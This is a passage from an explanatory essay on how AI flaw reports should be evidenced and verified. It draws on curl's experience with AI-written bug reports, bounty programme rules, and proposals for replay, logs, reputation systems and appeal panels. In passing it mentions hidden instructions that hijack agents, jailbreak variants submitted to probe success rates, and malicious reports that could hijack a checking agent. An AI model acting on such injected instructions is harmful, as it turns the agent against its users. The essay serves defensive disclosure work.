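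Tests of agents can also harm other people. To measure how often a hidden instruction hijacks an agent, a tester must place it where an agent will read it, and a stranger's agent might read it too. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that testers must use their own test accounts as victims and must not put real accounts at risk. OpenAI also requires testers who connect an agent to outside tools to follow the tool providers' terms, which may forbid repeated automated visits.

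These rules are necessary, but they make the evidence less realistic. A test mailbox with five invented emails may give a different success rate from a real one with ten years of messages. The developer may be able to build a more realistic test environment, which is another reason for it to run the larger test.

### The flood of AI-written bug reports

Recipients have good reason to want stronger evidence, as software security has shown. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. In September 2025, lead developer Daniel Stenberg and six other maintainers were receiving three or four security reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Each report took from a few hours to several days to assess, and most weren't security problems.

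Some reports were fabrications written by AI. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that described a crash in a function that didn't exist and included an invented debugging session. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Bans didn't work well, because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Stenberg's project stopped paying for reports in early 2026.

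The reports then improved, but the workload grew. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that fabricated reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that reports now often came with good reproducers (code that triggers the bug). The rate reached about ten new reports a day, roughly 20 times the 2025 figure, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In November, a scanning service from Anthropic that curl had asked to join sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The service itself rated 44 of them low severity, Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

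Stenberg's slides state that higher-quality reports take more time, so better evidence didn't reduce the work per report. A maintainer can dismiss a report of a crash that doesn't happen, but has to decide whether a real bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is, which is harder.

Other programmes tightened their rules or closed:

- **curl** moved reports of low and medium severity into public view on 26 October. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that this wouldn't reduce the work but might spread it among more people.
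- **Google** began to require stronger proof for its open-source bounty in March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, reports that Google paused most of the programme in October until 2027, because the vast majority of automated submissions weren't valid.
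- **GitHub**, the code-hosting site, began to insist on a working proof of concept that shows real harm. GitHub welcomes AI tools if the reporter has checked the output. GitHub (2026) then cut its public rewards in July and created an invitation-only tier, where a high-severity finding earns $20,000 instead of $5,000.
- **The Internet Bug Bounty** paused new reports altogether, according to SecurityWeek.

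Google describes a flood of mostly invalid reports, while curl describes a flood of mostly accurate ones. Money may explain part of the difference, because curl had stopped paying for reports while Google offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw.

#### Does the lesson carry over to AI flaws?

The software practice of requiring a working proof of concept carries over only partly to AI flaws. It filters software reports well because the recipient can usually run the proof of concept once and see the result. For an intermittent AI flaw, one rerun that doesn't show the flaw proves little, so an equally strong filter would require many trials from the reporter and many more from the recipient.

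Fabrication is also harder to spot when outputs vary. One attempt to reproduce an invented software crash will expose it, but several reruns without a failure might not disprove an invented "8 failures in 20". If the reporter used a hosted product, the developer's logs are the best check.

The larger risk is probably too many reports that are true but unimportant. Anyone with a script can collect real bad outputs, as the $50 jailbreaks at DEF CON showed. Stenberg describes something similar in curl, where AI tools find strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Requiring more trials wouldn't filter out such reports, because an unimportant failure can be perfectly reproducible. Reporters would have to explain who could encounter the failure and what harm it would do.

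Scope rules can exclude too many reports. GitHub generally treats prompt injection through content that the user gave to an AI tool, and unexpected model output from untrusted input, as the user's responsibility. OpenAI's bounty pays for some of these prompt injection attacks, so a report with the same evidence could be in scope at OpenAI but not at GitHub.

AI developers are also under less outside pressure to respond. Stenberg considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, so another body could issue the identifier if curl refused. No comparable process yet forces an AI developer to recognise a flaw in its model's behaviour.

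Stenberg observes that building a reproducer used to be a complicated part of reporters' work, but in 2026 it takes a prompt or two with AI tools. The same tools could run trials and fill in a configuration record. But they also make reports longer, often hundreds of lines. Stenberg wants a brief first paragraph written by a person, and GitHub asks for a short summary, steps with evidence, and a statement of impact. An AI flaw report could follow the same pattern, with the trial log attached.

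### How can reporters and developers share the work?

#### A short first report, with trials later

The reporter sends the conversation, the time, the visible settings and a sentence on why the output is wrong. The developer checks whether the claim is plausible and important, then runs the trials.

The developer pays for most of this, but 20 reruns of a chat prompt on Fable 5.2 would cost less than a dollar at list price. A small company that builds on someone else's model might need help from that model's developer or a coordinator. Triage in software security gets some outside funding. According to daily.dev, five AI and cloud companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million towards AI tools that help open-source maintainers sort reports.

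The weakness is that the developer has a reason to stop testing early, because three runs without the flaw take little effort and "could not reproduce" closes the case. The reply should therefore give the number of runs, the model snapshot, the settings, and who or what judged the outputs, as a good report would. If the developer tested a newer snapshot than the reporter used, the reply should say so.

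#### Automated replay

Cattell and colleagues propose automated verification that would periodically retest the saved samples after the first check, in case the flaw returns. The developer would pay for each retest, and the cost would depend on the kind of report. At the prices above, 100 runs for each of 1,000 chat reports would cost about $4,000 on Fable 5.2. The same number of runs for 1,000 reports on 200-step agent tasks would cost about $8.5 million without discounts, so someone would have to choose which of those reports to replay.

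Replay could also help attackers. If the system returned a success rate for every submission, someone could submit 50 versions of a jailbreak and keep the best. Developers could reduce this risk by limiting submissions and delaying the release of exact rates. Replays of agent attacks need an isolated environment, or a malicious report could hijack the agent checking it.

Cattell and colleagues also suggest adding the samples to both the developer's training data and its test data. Training on them would make later clean results on those prompts much less informative, so the developer should keep some samples out of training.

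#### A common log format

McGregor and colleagues used the format from Inspect, a testing framework published by the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The format stores each input, result and setting in a standard structure, so the judges could read every report in the same way.

Participants could package this data themselves, but most used a web interface that recorded it for them, and most accepted reports came through that interface. A log format therefore helps most when software fills it in. Most of the work then falls to whoever builds and runs the testing platform, and the reporter only has to use it.

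A log that the reporter keeps protects less against selective reporting than the complete DEF CON record does. Someone could run five batches of 20 trials and submit only the worst batch, and that log would look complete. To prevent this, the platform or the developer has to hold the record, or at least be able to compare it with the account's full history.

A full record also exposes everything else the reporter typed, including private material and unfinished ideas for attacks. Using a separate account for testing limits this exposure. Even with a complete log, a reporter can misread the contents and make an incorrect claim.

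#### Reputation systems

Bug bounty platforms sort reporters by how often their past submissions were valid. McGregor and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI flaws. They say that, in a commercial setting, they would have blocked people whose own data contradicted their claims. GitHub now requires a minimum score on HackerOne, but newcomers can send up to four reports while they build a record.

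This system puts newcomers at a disadvantage. The man with the wrong dose may report only one flaw in his life, and he has no score. A strict system might also have shut out the DEF CON security engineer, whose first reports were rejected, before he learned what the judges wanted.

Varying outputs can also make the process unfair to reporters. If a flaw appears in 10% of outputs, a developer who reruns the prompt three times will miss it 73% of the time. Marking the report invalid on that basis would punish an honest reporter for bad luck. A failed rerun should count against a reporter only if the developer ran enough trials to contradict the claim, or if the logs show that the reported output never existed.

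#### A panel for disputes

Cattell and colleagues propose a process in which the developer first checks whether the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the model card. The developer can reject the report at either stage, and the reporter can appeal to independent adjudicators. HackerOne and Bugcrowd already offer mediation or appeals for software bugs.

The panel matters most when a developer rejects a valid report by citing statistics that nobody else can check. Suppose Example Chat's developer replies that its product helps with fewer than 0.1% of fraud requests, which is within its normal limits. The reporter found 8 failures in 20 runs of one prompt. Both figures could be correct, but the reporter can't see which requests the developer counted, who judged the answers or which snapshot produced them.

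The panel could ask for that information and decide with the developer how much the reporter may see. The panel shouldn't rely only on the developer's summary, since a developer can select favourable data as easily as a reporter can. It would get a better check by drawing its own random sample from the logs, or by choosing new prompts and watching the developer run them.

The adjudicators have to be paid, and reporters may distrust a panel that developers fund directly. Charging for appeals would exclude ordinary users. A levy on all participating developers, owed whether they win or lose, would weaken the link between the panel's funding and its verdicts. The panel would also need to limit how many cases it takes, because even the 200 reports at DEF CON kept a team of judges busy for two days.

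### What if the evidence is illegal, private or dangerous?

Some evidence should never go into an ordinary report, however useful it would be. Possessing child sexual abuse material can itself be a crime, so a reporter shouldn't save such output or run the prompt again, since that could create more of it.

Child safety experts suggested to Longpre and colleagues that reporters make two separate reports. For the first, the reporter would follow official guidance on sending details to an authority, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. The second would go through FLARE-AI and contain only safe, structured facts, such as the model's name and the type of risk. Some experts wanted the second report to have no free text. FLARE-AI adopted the first part of the suggestion but blocks its ordinary report in these cases. This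 is safer, but the developer may have to wait to hear from the authority.

Recipients should also ask for less evidence when an output contains private data. According to besthub.dev's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, the rules of OpenAI's security bounty require a tester who encounters other people's data to stop, report it and delete all copies. A reporter who follows that rule can't also run 20 trials. The reporter can instead describe the data ("a stranger's street address and phone number") and give the session identifier and the time, so that the developer can find the output in its own logs.

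FLARE-AI is also designed to scan free text for personal information. This should catch some mistakes, but an automatic scan can miss an unusual address or remove a detail that the developer needs.

Dangerous instructions are different because a qualified person may need to read them to judge whether they would work. For its bug bounty on biological risks, OpenAI vets applicants, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement and gives them access to a dedicated platform. Someone who finds such an output by accident should ask the developer for a secure channel before sending it, and leave the text out of any public version of the report.

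| Evidence | Leave out of the ordinary report | Send instead | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material | The output, the prompt and any new trials | Model, time and type of risk, where the law and the form allow it | The authority, and the developer under legal advice |
| Private data | The data itself and all copies | Kind of data, session identifier and time | The developer, or a panel with access to its logs |
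| Dangerous instructions | The working details | Subject, settings, and the count and label for each trial | Vetted experts who receive the full outputs separately |

For dangerous instructions, the reporter can also include a hash of each withheld file. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the developer disputes the report, an expert can use the hash to confirm that the file is the one the reporter had when filing it. The hash doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, so the expert still needs the developer's logs or a new run of the model.

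A downloadable model has no central logs, so a report about private data would need to include the exact prompt, the version of the model's weights, the software and the random seed. With these, an authorised recipient may be able to regenerate the output, so the reporter wouldn't have to send it.
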